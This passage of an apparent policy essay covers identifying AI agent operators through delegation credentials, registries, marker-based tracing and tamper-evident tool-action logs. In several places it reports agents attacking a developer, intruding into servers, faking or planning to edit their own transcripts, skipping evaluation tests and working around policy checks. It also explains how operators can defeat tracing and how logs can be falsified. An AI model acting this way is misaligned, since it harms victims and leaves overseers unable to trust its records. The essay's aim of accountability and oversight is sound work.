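In the story about the household assistant, the logs contain the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody admits to running that agent. Any program can use such a name. Even an accurate name would identify only the model's developer, which probably had nothing to do with the intrusion. The instructions could have come from the household, from a network-mapping service that its agents had consulted, or from a stranger.

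An internet address identifies a network connection. A cloud company can run many customers' agents through a few addresses, and copies of one agent can act from several addresses at once. Hugging Face had plenty of traffic to examine in July, but Chocron and colleagues point out that it had no standard way to tell from that traffic that OpenAI was the company to contact.

Access tokens are more useful. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password to show that an account holder has given it access. If the account is at a bank, the bank has already checked the holder's identity, so a token can nearly provide thin identity. But Chan and colleagues note that some services know their users only by a pseudonym, and that agents have no comparable way to identify themselves to one another. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a working GitHub account all week,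 but he learned only its username from the account, crabby-rathbun.

A token can also point to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and an investigator who relied on those logins to identify the operator would have looked at the users first.

These problems get worse as an agent's work spreads to copies of itself and to other agents. Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing agent has a token for a supplier's website. If it copies itself, the supplier sees one account doing many things at once. If it gives part of the job to sub-agents that use other companies' models, they may log in with the software vendor's credentials. If it hires a freight broker's customs agent, the port sees only the broker. Each login may be valid, but the vendor's and the broker's don't lead back to the hotel chain.

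Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about existing software. They argue that client-server systems, in which one program sends requests and another decides whether to grant them, already address several worries about agents, and arguably constrain them more than the law constrains human agents. They have a fair point about prevention, since a payment server can refuse a request however persuasive the agent is. But such systems are less help to someone like Shambaugh, who needed the operator's name and ran no server whose approval the agent required.

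### Credentials that pass from operator to agent to sub-agent

Once someone has verified an operator's identity, a delegation credential can link that identity to an agent. The credential is a digital document in which one party gives another limited authority to act on its behalf. Its security comes from a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer uses a secret key to sign the document, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

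In the towel example, it could work like this:

1. A registry confirms the hotel chain's identity and records its public key.
2. The chain signs a credential for its purchasing agent. The credential contains an agent identifier, an expiry date and a list of permissions, such as buying linen for up to $20,000.
3. The purchasing agent signs a narrower credential for the sub-agent that collects quotes. It lasts two hours and covers asking for prices but not placing orders.
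4. The sub-agent presents both credentials to the mill. The mill's software checks both signatures and confirms that the second credential grants nothing that the first did not.
5. If the chain wants to stop the work, it revokes the first credential. Both then fail the next time anyone checks them.

This would have helped with more than identification. If a towel costs $4, the order the employee wanted comes to $19,200 and the mistaken one to $230,400. The mill's software would have rejected the larger order because it exceeded the agent's authority.

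If the purchasing agent makes seventeen copies of itself and each presents the same credential, every order can still be traced to the hotel chain. But the copies could together exceed the spending limit. If each spent $20,000 at a different supplier, the total would be $340,000, so the limit works only if all the suppliers check a shared running total.

Hiring an outside agent needs a different rule, because the chain does not control the broker's customs agent and should not appear to. That agent should present the broker's credential and proof that the chain asked for the work. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill on consumer agents, has a related rule in its June draft. An agent could transfer a user's authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would take on the same duties as the first.

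The technology for linking an agent to its operator is fairly close to ready. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities and standards bodies, find that existing and proposed standards support giving an agent narrow, revocable authority and making verifiable claims about who is behind it. But a credential is useful only if the other side can read it, so incompatible standards could leave the mill unable to check most of its customers.

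Credentials also link an agent to its operator only when someone asks to see them. In the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, the AI manager could use the company's digital certificate to grant limited permissions to subordinate agents, and an action taken without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. That rule is sensible for contracts, because a supplier can insist on seeing the certificate before shipping anything. But an agent that enters a server without permission has no reason to present a certificate, so the rule would be a bad one for break-ins, and the law would need to let victims prove the agent's connection to its operator by other evidence.

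### Rival designs for a registry

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved an order. A mill receiving the order still needs to know that the key belongs to a hotel chain with an address and a bank account. A registry supplies that information, and the main proposals differ on who must register and who can read the entries.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, develops the idea she put forward in *Fortune* two years earlier. Her model is still company registration, which means that a person with a claim doesn't have to track down the shareholders. She argues that the law should require a similar register to give agents operating with high autonomy in markets public, durable and traceable identification. If the law made users or developers strictly liable for their agents, it would have to publicly link each agent to the person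 or business that would pay. If it instead let agents own property and be sued, the register would also have to record each agent's assets and obligations.

Hadfield would also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. The state could then stop a dangerous agent from doing business by revoking that registration.

Her best argument for a public register concerns people who never chose to deal with an agent. A private scheme can set rules only for its members and the parties to a transaction, and Shambaugh was neither. Only a law could have required MJ Rathbun's operator to be identifiable to him.

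*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary registry with three tiers, which is meant to be attractive enough that governments need not require registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with legal protections as a reward for joining. For full registration, the registrant must post a surety bond, which is money guaranteed in advance to cover claims, and adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. The registry would run on a blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls. Werbach expects the resulting information to make agents insurable, which would attract more registrants.

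Werbach proposes limiting the liability of people who register, so that fear of liability doesn't keep them from registering. A bank or a hotel chain might accept that offer, but a hobbyist with $3,000 in savings has little to protect and would gain more from staying anonymous. The cap would also reduce what victims can recover, except at the top tier, where the bond would pay at least part of their claims. Werbach would let courts set limited liability aside in some cases, as they already can with companies, but victims would have to go to court to ask for this.

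**A federal register of consumer agents.** Senator Warner released the draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as a consumer protection measure for online commerce, administered by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its main purpose is to stop large platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. In exchange for access, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC and accept duties of care and loyalty to their users.

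The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, covers agents that a user has authorised to act on a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The FTC could let a provider register by vouching for itself, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly require that evaluation to finish before an agent gets access, so an agent might operate for six months on its provider's word. The FTC could later deregister a provider that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents whose providers had not registered.

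Someone who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider under the draft and would have to register too. For everyone else, the register would name the company offering the agent, not the person who gave it a task. The provider would keep records of the agent's actions, but the draft gives only the user a right to see them.

The bill would have done little about the incidents of 2026. It would not have covered agents that break into servers without applying for access, nor the incidents at the State Department and the Philadelphia police, which are not consumer platforms. The towel order would also fall outside it, because the linen mill has fewer than 50 million customers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not deal with agents that operate a user's own browser and appear to a website as the user. This is a large gap because such tools are already widely used.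 The bill also leaves open who pays when a registered agent makes a mistake.

Its most useful contribution to thin identity may be the technical standards it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or write. These would cover delegation credentials, checking an agent's identity and registration, and revoking authority in real time. A mill could use those standards even if the register never covered its customers.

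A pseudonymous register would let an outsider confirm that somebody is responsible for an agent without learning who it is. The design came from a workshop that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe, and is mainly a response to the privacy objection discussed below.

| Design | Who registers | What an outsider can learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Autonomous agents that take part in markets | Who is legally answerable and where to send legal papers | Proposal that needs a law |
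| Werbach | Agents whose operators volunteer | An identifier, with more at higher tiers | Proposal that needs no mandate |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents that act for users on large platforms | Whether the provider has registered | Bill in committee |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Agents, each tied to a person or company | That someone is answerable, with the name available after harm | Proposal that industry could start |

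The United States has no registration scheme specific to AI, according to Hadfield, but China registers algorithms and chatbots. China's scheme shows that a government can run an AI register, although it addresses a different problem. Registering a chatbot identifies the company that offers it, but a victim would still need that company's records to find the customer who gave the chatbot a task.

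Private groups may build registries sooner than legislatures. *Agent Identity Registry*, a proposal published through the Internet Engineering Task Force in April 2026, copies the system for internet domain names. One body would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases, and registrars would check applicants and issue login tokens. The strongest form of identity would depend on a physical device, so a ticket reseller who wanted 500 identities would need 500 devices. Agents without a device could still join at a lower level of trust. The device requirement would make it expensive to create many fake agents, but a device doesn't identify a person, so someone would still have to record who owns it.

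In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson supports a non-governmental registry tied to the proposed .agent domain, with audits like those of public companies. Either scheme could help businesses that want to deal with identified agents, but neither could compel an operator like MJ Rathbun's to join.

A register can also correctly name an operator who cannot be held responsible. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes agents whose creators have died, have disappeared, or live in a country that ordinary legal action cannot reach. With renewal deadlines, the registrations of dead or missing operators would lapse. A register would need to require operators abroad to have a local representative who accepts legal papers, as company registers often do, and preferably to post a bond.

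### Tracing an agent that nobody has identified

Some agents will have no credential or register entry. Chocron and colleagues designed a way to trace them through the company that hosts the model. They say that investigators can already trace an individual agent by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but that this takes too long to repeat for thousands of incidents.

The method needs an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, that the companies hosting models have agreed to deal with. When a victim reports a harmful agent, the authority places a distinctive marker in something the agent is about to read, in the simplest case an invented reference number in a message. The authority notes the time and sends the marker to the hosting companies. Each company searches what its models read within a few moments of that time and ranks the sessions that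 match. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or release the account holder's name through legal process.

The search takes place inside the host's systems, so the authority sees nothing from unrelated sessions. The host learns that someone suspects one of its accounts, but it must not tell the account holder about the request. The victim might learn only that the agent has stopped.

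Chocron and colleagues tested this on agents that hold conversations, agents that read web pages, and an agent that attempts hacking exercises in an isolated environment. Reference numbers worked almost perfectly. In the conversations and hacking exercises, the search recovered every number that the model received. But ordinary software may summarise a page before the model reads it and leave the number out. The researchers therefore also tried markers that would survive a summary, made from a combination of common features such as a topic and a tone of voice. The table gives results for markers with five features.

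| Agent's activity | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

Even a low error rate can flag many innocent sessions. If a host has 10,000 conversations in progress when the agent reads the marker, and one of them is the right one, an error rate of 1.5% would also flag about 150 innocent sessions. For web pages, the figure would be 1,060. Stricter settings for conversations, which used nine features and required at least six to match, reduced the error rate to 0.2%, or 20 innocent sessions in 10,000, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations.

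A second marker, planted later, would narrow the list. If the two searches made errors independently, about two in 10,000 innocent accounts would match both (0.015 × 0.015), while the responsible account would match both about 93% of the time. The errors probably would not be fully independent, because an account that handles angry customers in the morning is likely to handle more of them in the afternoon. Even so, one match is not enough to justify suspending an account.

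Chocron and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the test. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to work with and may have inflated the results. In the hacking test, a single false match among 150 sessions moves the error rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The conversations were synthetic. When the researchers simulated an operator who understood the method and worked against it, the detection rate for marked conversations dropped to 19%, compared with 71% for hacking sessions and 94% for web pages. In separate tests, the same countermeasures made the agents worse at their tasks.

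The method works only when a company hosts the model, so it doesn't cover anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer. The agent must also still be active to read the marker. The model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police had presumably finished its run long before Anthropic noticed.

The agent MJ Rathbun would have been a better candidate for this kind of tracing because it was active on GitHub for days. GitHub's abuse team could have put a reference number in a comment and asked the model companies to look for it. The operator used models from several companies, so GitHub would have had to ask all of them, but the company whose model read the comment could have found the operator's account.

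The account might still not belong to the operator of record. In the towel example, the software vendor holds the account with the model's developer, so a successful trace would end at the vendor. The vendor would then have to search its own records to identify the hotel chain. A rule that relies on tracing should require companies that resell access to a model to keep a record of which customer each session belonged to.

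### The privacy objection

Someone planning to leave a violent partner might use an agent to compare flats, write to landlords and pay a deposit. A journalist might use one to request documents from a company under investigation. Both have good reasons to withhold their names. If every agent carried a permanent public identifier, everyone an agent dealt with could record the same number. Anyone who combined those records would have a history of what the person had done through the agent, and a single leak linking the number to their name would expose all of it.

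The register would also be valuable to thieves and governments, a danger Chan and colleagues raised in 2024. Hadfield and colleagues accept this concern and compare an agent's ID to a passport, which links to information about where its holder has been. They add that people who don't use agents may be inconvenienced by having to prove that they are not agents themselves.

Asking for identification less often is part of the answer. People need ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop, and Hadfield and colleagues would similarly keep strict checks for consequential actions, such as opening accounts or renting AI chips. A duty that applied only to high-impact agents would not cover an agent that just compares flats. It would cover an agent with an unrestricted browser by default, but the user could stay anonymous by blocking the agent from making payments or taking other serious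 actions. Paying the deposit on a flat would be harder to exempt, although the bank already knows who is paying.

For agents that do need an identity, the workshop's design lets an agent prove that someone is answerable for it without naming that person. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legally responsible person or company and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing web-login systems, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user. The landlord and the bank would therefore see two unrelated codes and could not use them to match their records.

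The landlord could ignore the code, ask the registry to confirm that it is valid, or request more information from the agent's profile. The profile could list the models the agent uses, the company that provides it, what it is authorized to do and who granted that authority. A neutral third party could hold sensitive details, including the name, and release some or all of them only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm.

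Giving an agent a separate code for each business is a good way to prevent routine tracking by businesses. It preserves most of the benefit of registration, because an operator who knows that a court can unseal the name has nearly as much reason to be careful as one whose name is public. However, it would make investigations harder, because ten shops cheated by the same agent could not tell from their codes that it was the same one. The registry would have to make that connection when several complaints arrived.

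A court order could have taken weeks, which would have been too slow for Shambaugh. The registry could forward his complaint to the operator without revealing the operator's name, and suspend the agent's identifier if no reply came within, say, 24 hours. Suspension could require much weaker evidence than disclosure because, unlike disclosure, it is easy to reverse if the complaint turns out to be false.

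The design is less convincing as protection against governments. Whoever runs the registry can connect every code to a person, and a state could demand the whole list. Dividing the information between two organisations in different countries would make this harder, since neither could identify anyone alone. But a country that punishes criticism of its leaders can obtain a valid court order against a critic. No database design can prevent this, which is a strong reason not to require registration for agents that only publish opinions.

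Hadfield and colleagues say that industry could start the scheme without new legislation and that checking an agent's identity would be optional. Under a voluntary scheme, the people most likely to misuse anonymity would not register. A law could make registration compulsory for high-impact agents while keeping names sealed, which would combine this design with the legal requirement Hadfield proposes in her own paper.

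Tracing agents through model hosts works only if hosts keep a searchable record of what everyone's agents have read, tied to accounts, for as long as a search might be needed. This may look more private than registration because ordinary users disclose nothing in advance, but the logs reveal far more than a list of names. Many hosts already keep such logs, and a legal duty to keep them would turn a business practice into the kind of surveillance record that the objection is about. Short retention periods would limit the damage, but tracing would then miss incidents like the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took nearly two months to find.

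Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity than individuals do. A hotel chain already files its name and address with the state, so publicly linking it to its purchasing agent reveals little beyond the fact that it uses one. It might not want competitors to see which suppliers the agent contacts, but separate identifiers would prevent that. Hadfield's public register therefore suits companies, while the sealed register suits private individuals such as MJ Rathbun's operator. A court could have released that operator's name to Shambaugh without making it public.

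## What an auditable record of tool actions contains

Even if Shambaugh had known the operator's name, he would have needed a record he could trust to decide whether to believe that nobody ordered the attack on him.

A record of tool actions is auditable if an outsider can tell from it what the agent did, under whose authority and in what order, and whether anyone has changed the record. A record can mention every action and still leave out details an auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An entry such as "order placed with linen mill" has the same fault, because it can't settle the dispute between the hotel chain and the mill over how many towels were ordered.

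One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If a manager must approve every payment above $10,000 and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

### Debugging logs and reasoning traces

Many companies that build agents already keep logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists tracing platforms that capture an agent's prompts and tool use for debugging and monitoring. These logs are for the people who run the agent, who may keep only a sample, delete it after a week or overwrite a bad entry. That does little harm when they are looking for a bug, but the mill could not rely on such a log in a dispute with the company that keeps it.

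Ordinary logs also tend to be poor records of what an agent was authorized to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that agent logs commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but record permissions and reasoning less consistently. A program can record timing automatically, but someone has to decide to attach the relevant permission to each action.

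Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often save this reasoning trace. But a line such as "I will now pay the mill" does not prove that the agent paid, and an agent can pay without writing one. Agents can also fake their transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. The log should therefore come from the software that carries out the actions, with the reasoning trace kept separately as supporting material.

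### Which fields to keep, and which to report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) bases its fields on what could have caused an incident and what evidence would test each possibility. In the towel order, the sub-agent may have overlooked the words "orders in dozens". A bug in the vendor's scaffolding may have cut them off before the model saw them, or they may have been hidden in a footnote on the mill's website. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the web page, the text that the scaffolding passed to the model, and the model's reply.

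Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep and release to investigators on request.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, reasoning traces, times, anonymised user and session identifiers |
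| System | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation | Training details and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets an agent do, what login it needs | Each call the agent made or attempted, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors |

Their recommendations are for developers and deployers. No single company would hold everything listed in the last column. The hotel chain has its employee's instructions but knows nothing about how another firm trained the model. As operator of record, it would need contracts that require the vendor and the developer to keep their parts of the record.

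The list needs two additions if the log is also to show who authorised each action. First, the log should record the permission each action relied on, including exactly what a human approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window. The firm's authorisation server has no matching permission for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that someone using the account confirmed something, not that a named person approved sending this document to this address.

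Second, the log should include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a human to approve the new version. A log of only successful actions would show one approved email, and nobody could tell from it that the agent had been working around a rule.

### A sample log

This short log records the towel order, except that here the purchasing agent, PA-7, leaves the payment to a third sub-agent. The log also omits the check on delivery dates. G-1 is the delegation credential that the hotel chain gave PA-7, and G-2 and G-3 are narrower credentials that PA-7 issued to its sub-agents.

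| No. | Time (UTC) | Actor | Action | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Employee 212 | Gives PA-7 the task "4,800 towels, lowest price" | Purchasing role | Task accepted |
| 2 | 14:02:15 | PA-7 | Starts sub-agent Q-1 to collect quotes | G-1: buy linen, no spending limit | Q-1 running under G-2: ask for prices only |
| 3 | 14:05:41 | Q-1 | Reads the mill's price page | G-2 | "$4.00 per towel. Orders in dozens." |
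| 4 | 14:05:58 | Q-1 | Sends a summary to PA-7 | G-2 | "Linen mill: $4.00 per towel" |
| 5 | 14:11:20 | PA-7 | Orders from the mill, quantity 4,800 | G-1 | Order 8841 accepted, total $230,400 |
| 6 | 14:11:26 | PA-7 | Starts sub-agent P-1 to pay for order 8841 | G-1 | P-1 running under G-3: pay order 8841 in full |
| 7 | 14:11:33 | P-1 | Pays the mill $230,400 | G-3, issued by PA-7 under G-1 | Paid, reference 5520 |

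The vendor's software lost the detail about dozens between entries 3 and 4. By entry 5, PA-7 had received a total twelve times too high and went ahead anyway. P-1's payment traces back through G-3 and G-1 to the hotel chain, which had set no spending limit. No entry shows a person approving the sum, so the chain could not blame the employee for approving it.

The vendor's full record would also include the web page itself, the model and tool versions, and everything each model read and wrote. The mill needs far less, and entries 5 and 7 would probably be enough until the dispute became about who was at fault for the mistake.

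### How a hash chain exposes changes

The vendor has a motive to delete "Orders in dozens" from entry 3 and blame the mill's website. A hash chain can expose that edit. It uses a hash function, H, which turns text of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives it too. Each value in the chain depends on the new entry and on the previous value:

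h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

As a toy example, let H multiply the previous value by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and the seven entries are 12, 45, 80, 33, 61, 27 and 94. Someone then changes entry 3 from 80 to 81.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ | h₆ | h₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 29 | 83 | 14 | 59 | 40 | 74 |
| Entry 3 changed | 12 | 29 | 84 | 21 | 08 | 83 | 75 |

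Every value from h₃ onwards is different. With this toy function, a forger could restore the final value of 74 by also changing entry 7 from 94 to 93. Real hash functions prevent this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and also numbers the entries. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break.

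But the vendor still controls the file. It could edit entry 3, recalculate h₃ to h₇ and hand over an unbroken chain. Only someone who already held the original h₇ could detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Its design uses a blockchain as an outside anchor for the evidence and keeps sensitive material off it. An insurer or a public timestamping service could also hold the latest value where the operator can't change it.

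How often the outsider receives the latest value matters too. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests depositing it after every privileged action in high-risk settings, and perhaps only at the end of each mission in a simulator. If the vendor deposited a value only at midnight, it could rewrite the afternoon's towel order at any time before then. A SHA-256 value is only 32 bytes, so PA-7 could send the latest one to the mill with the order. The mill would then hold h₄, which already protects entry 3.

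Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A digital signature lets a third party verify the entries without relying on the original system.

None of this reveals an action the software never logged. If P-1 paid the mill a second time and wrote no entry, the chain would still connect the remaining entries. Numbering them would not help either, because the software numbers only what it writes. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making a coding agent's scaffolding falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

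### Who should write the log

The agent's own software is the most common place to keep a log, and the most informative, because it can record which sub-agent acted, for which task and with which permission. The alternative is to record actions where they leave the agent, either at the tool provider or at a gateway, a server that all the agent's requests must pass through. Wang and colleagues explain that this can capture activity outside the agent's own software, but someone then has to match each request to an agent and task.

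The more serious difference is whether an outsider can check the record without trusting the framework that writes it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen software frameworks for building agents and found none whose record can be checked this way. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes that log.

Software that isn't designed to deceive can also produce incomplete records. SWE-agent, a widely used framework for coding agents, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls at once. Dai and colleagues found that in unmodified runs it saved neither the requested calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had requested. Nothing in those records was false, and a reader would not have known that anything was missing.

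Their solution is a second log, which the agent's software cannot write to. It records what passes between the software and the model, the processes the software starts, and the files it changes. A program then compares the two logs. Items that appear only in the second log were omitted from the first, and items that appear only in the first were invented or altered.

In the strictest test, the researchers set the comparison rules before generating any records. The program caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Readers with only the agent's record did much worse, though in a different set of runs. A more careful auditor is therefore a poor substitute for a second log. The best-calibrated AI reader noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Human panels, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly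 suspected 10%.

A second log can repeat a false result, depending on what it records. In another experiment, the scaffolding changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of the model's traffic also contained the false pass. The record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a failure occurred. A purchasing agent needs the same protection, because a log of what its model read could contain a false payment receipt, but the payment service's records would show whether any money had moved.

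These were coding tasks of seven minutes or less, and the researchers ran the second log themselves. A company that controlled both logs could falsify both. As a check, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. This is some evidence that the logs were accurate, but an outsider would need access to a similar copy to rule out falsification by the operator.

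Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action. Payments and orders usually have one already, because the bank and the supplier keep their own records. Changes to files on the operator's own computers may have none, so a gateway or a separate monitoring program would have to record them. The hotel chain could run a gateway to check its vendor's log, but the mill would have more reason to trust the payment service's records than those from the chain's own gateway.

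In Zhao's invented case, a mail gateway also recorded four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log contained three. A person could have sent the fourth, because people used the same account. Giving each agent its own account would avoid that ambiguity at almost no cost.

The log must also be out of the agent's reach. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes keeping both the stored log and the key that signs it away from any tool the agent can call. This precaution is sensible because OpenAI's agents researched ways to edit their transcripts. Even then, a collector records only the calls that reach it, so auditors should not treat a missing session as evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. An agent that finds another route to the internet bypasses the gateway, and the best remaining evidence may be in the victim's log, as it was at Hugging Face.

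When agents from several companies work together, often none of them has the full record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. The broker's customs agent and the chain's purchasing agent would at least need to use the same reference number for the same shipment.

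### What logging costs

Tool calls can be recorded with little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a system that inspects each tool call, applies the operator's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply. Aegis's rule enforcement also wrongly stopped or held up 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would not happen in a system that only kept a log.

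The storage a log needs depends on how much content it keeps. At 2 kilobytes an entry, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fill about 7 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. If each entry came with a 2-megabyte web page or screenshot, the same agent would fill 20 gigabytes a day. A second log, kept to check the records, adds to this. Dai and colleagues' second log needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but in practice it was 2.78 times their size because two of the programs rewrote their whole file at every step.

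The plumbing firm's larger expense would be setting up the system and finding someone who can read the log. The firm would need a vendor that supplies the log ready-made and a second record from its bank.

### How long to keep it

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Like most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, these requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

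The Act sets minimum fields for records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those records must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, as Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. It does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence either, according to *Agent Flight Recorder*.

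Financial markets offer a better model for the record's fields. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/580, a trading venue's record of an order identifies the client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the trading firm, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. A regulator investigating a burst of strange orders can trace them to a particular algorithm and the firm that runs it. EU law also requires both the venue and the firm to keep order records for five years, which gives the regulator two sets to compare. Venues and their members must also synchronise their clocks, so that the sequence of events is clear across companies.

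AI agents are harder to cover this way because they deal with many thousands of websites and services rather than a limited number of trading venues with standard forms. But the two most useful features would be fairly easy to apply to payments and purchases. The payment service could record the agent identifier next to the account holder's name, and both sides could keep their records for the same period.

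AI companies' retention periods have been much shorter. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies normally stored nothing. An operator with such an agreement would have to keep the whole log itself if its agent were high-impact.

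The incidents of 2026 suggest that 30 days is too short. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic took at least 52 to notice the false police tip. Both involved the companies' own training or test runs, so the default retention period for customers did not apply. If the same agents had been working for customers under a 30-day limit, most of the evidence could have been deleted before anyone looked for it. Six months would have covered all the delays with known dates, though perhaps only just for the first visa applications, which Anthropic disclosed four to six months later.

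Lawsuits can come later still, since a buyer or seller in most US states has four years to sue over a contract for goods. A good compromise would be to keep the full log of a high-impact agent for six months, then delete the bulky contents and keep a short version for five years: who acted, what they did, the amount and the permission. A complaint should stop the deletion of anything relevant to it. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions, even before anyone reports an incident.

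### Personal data and trade secrets

A purchasing agent that reads email will collect staff members' sick notes, suppliers' mobile numbers and complaints about colleagues, and a full log would preserve them all. Making the log tamper-evident does not keep this information private. *AuthGuard-R* therefore recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only the evidence that an investigation would need. The log should also record an identifier for each access token instead of the token itself, because anyone who stole the log could use a recorded token to log in.

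*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. The system stores the contents of each entry encrypted and calculates the chain from a digest, a hash of those contents. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents but keeps the digest, the decision and the time. An auditor can still verify the whole chain and see, for example, that the agent made a request at 14:05 and that the system allowed it.

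Digests can leak short, predictable contents. A payment of up to $1 million, counted in cents, has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary computer could hash them all fairly quickly and see which one matches the digest. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator deletes the random number along with the contents.

The same method can protect trade secrets. The hotel chain could show the mill entries 5 and 7 in full and provide only digests of the others, which might include prices from rival mills. The mill could then recalculate the chain of digests without seeing its competitors' quotes. But this lets the hotel chain decide what to hide, and it might prefer to hide entry 3. Someone independent, such as a court-appointed expert, should be able to read the hidden entries and check that the hotel chain had a good reason to withhold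 them.

Vendors may also object to revealing their scaffolding code or standing instructions to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access, possibly at the company's own offices. This seems reasonable for serious incidents but would be too expensive for a dispute over a few hundred dollars, where the parties would have to rely on the redacted log.

### Actions without reasons

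Entry 4 shows that Q-1 left out the detail about dozens, but not why. The scaffolding's log would show whether a bug had cut the words off, but if the model received them and ignored them, the action log can't explain the omission any further.

A reasoning trace may help. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that skipped some of the tests in an evaluation after describing this way of cheating in its trace. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produces a model's actions, and that models penalised for writing about bad behaviour may learn to hide it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A logging rule that relied on readable reasoning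 could therefore become less useful with each new model, whereas a payment record does not depend on that reasoning.

Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a tool that reconstructs a model's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. These reconstructions can suggest explanations to test, but they are inferences and should not be logged as if the agent had written them.

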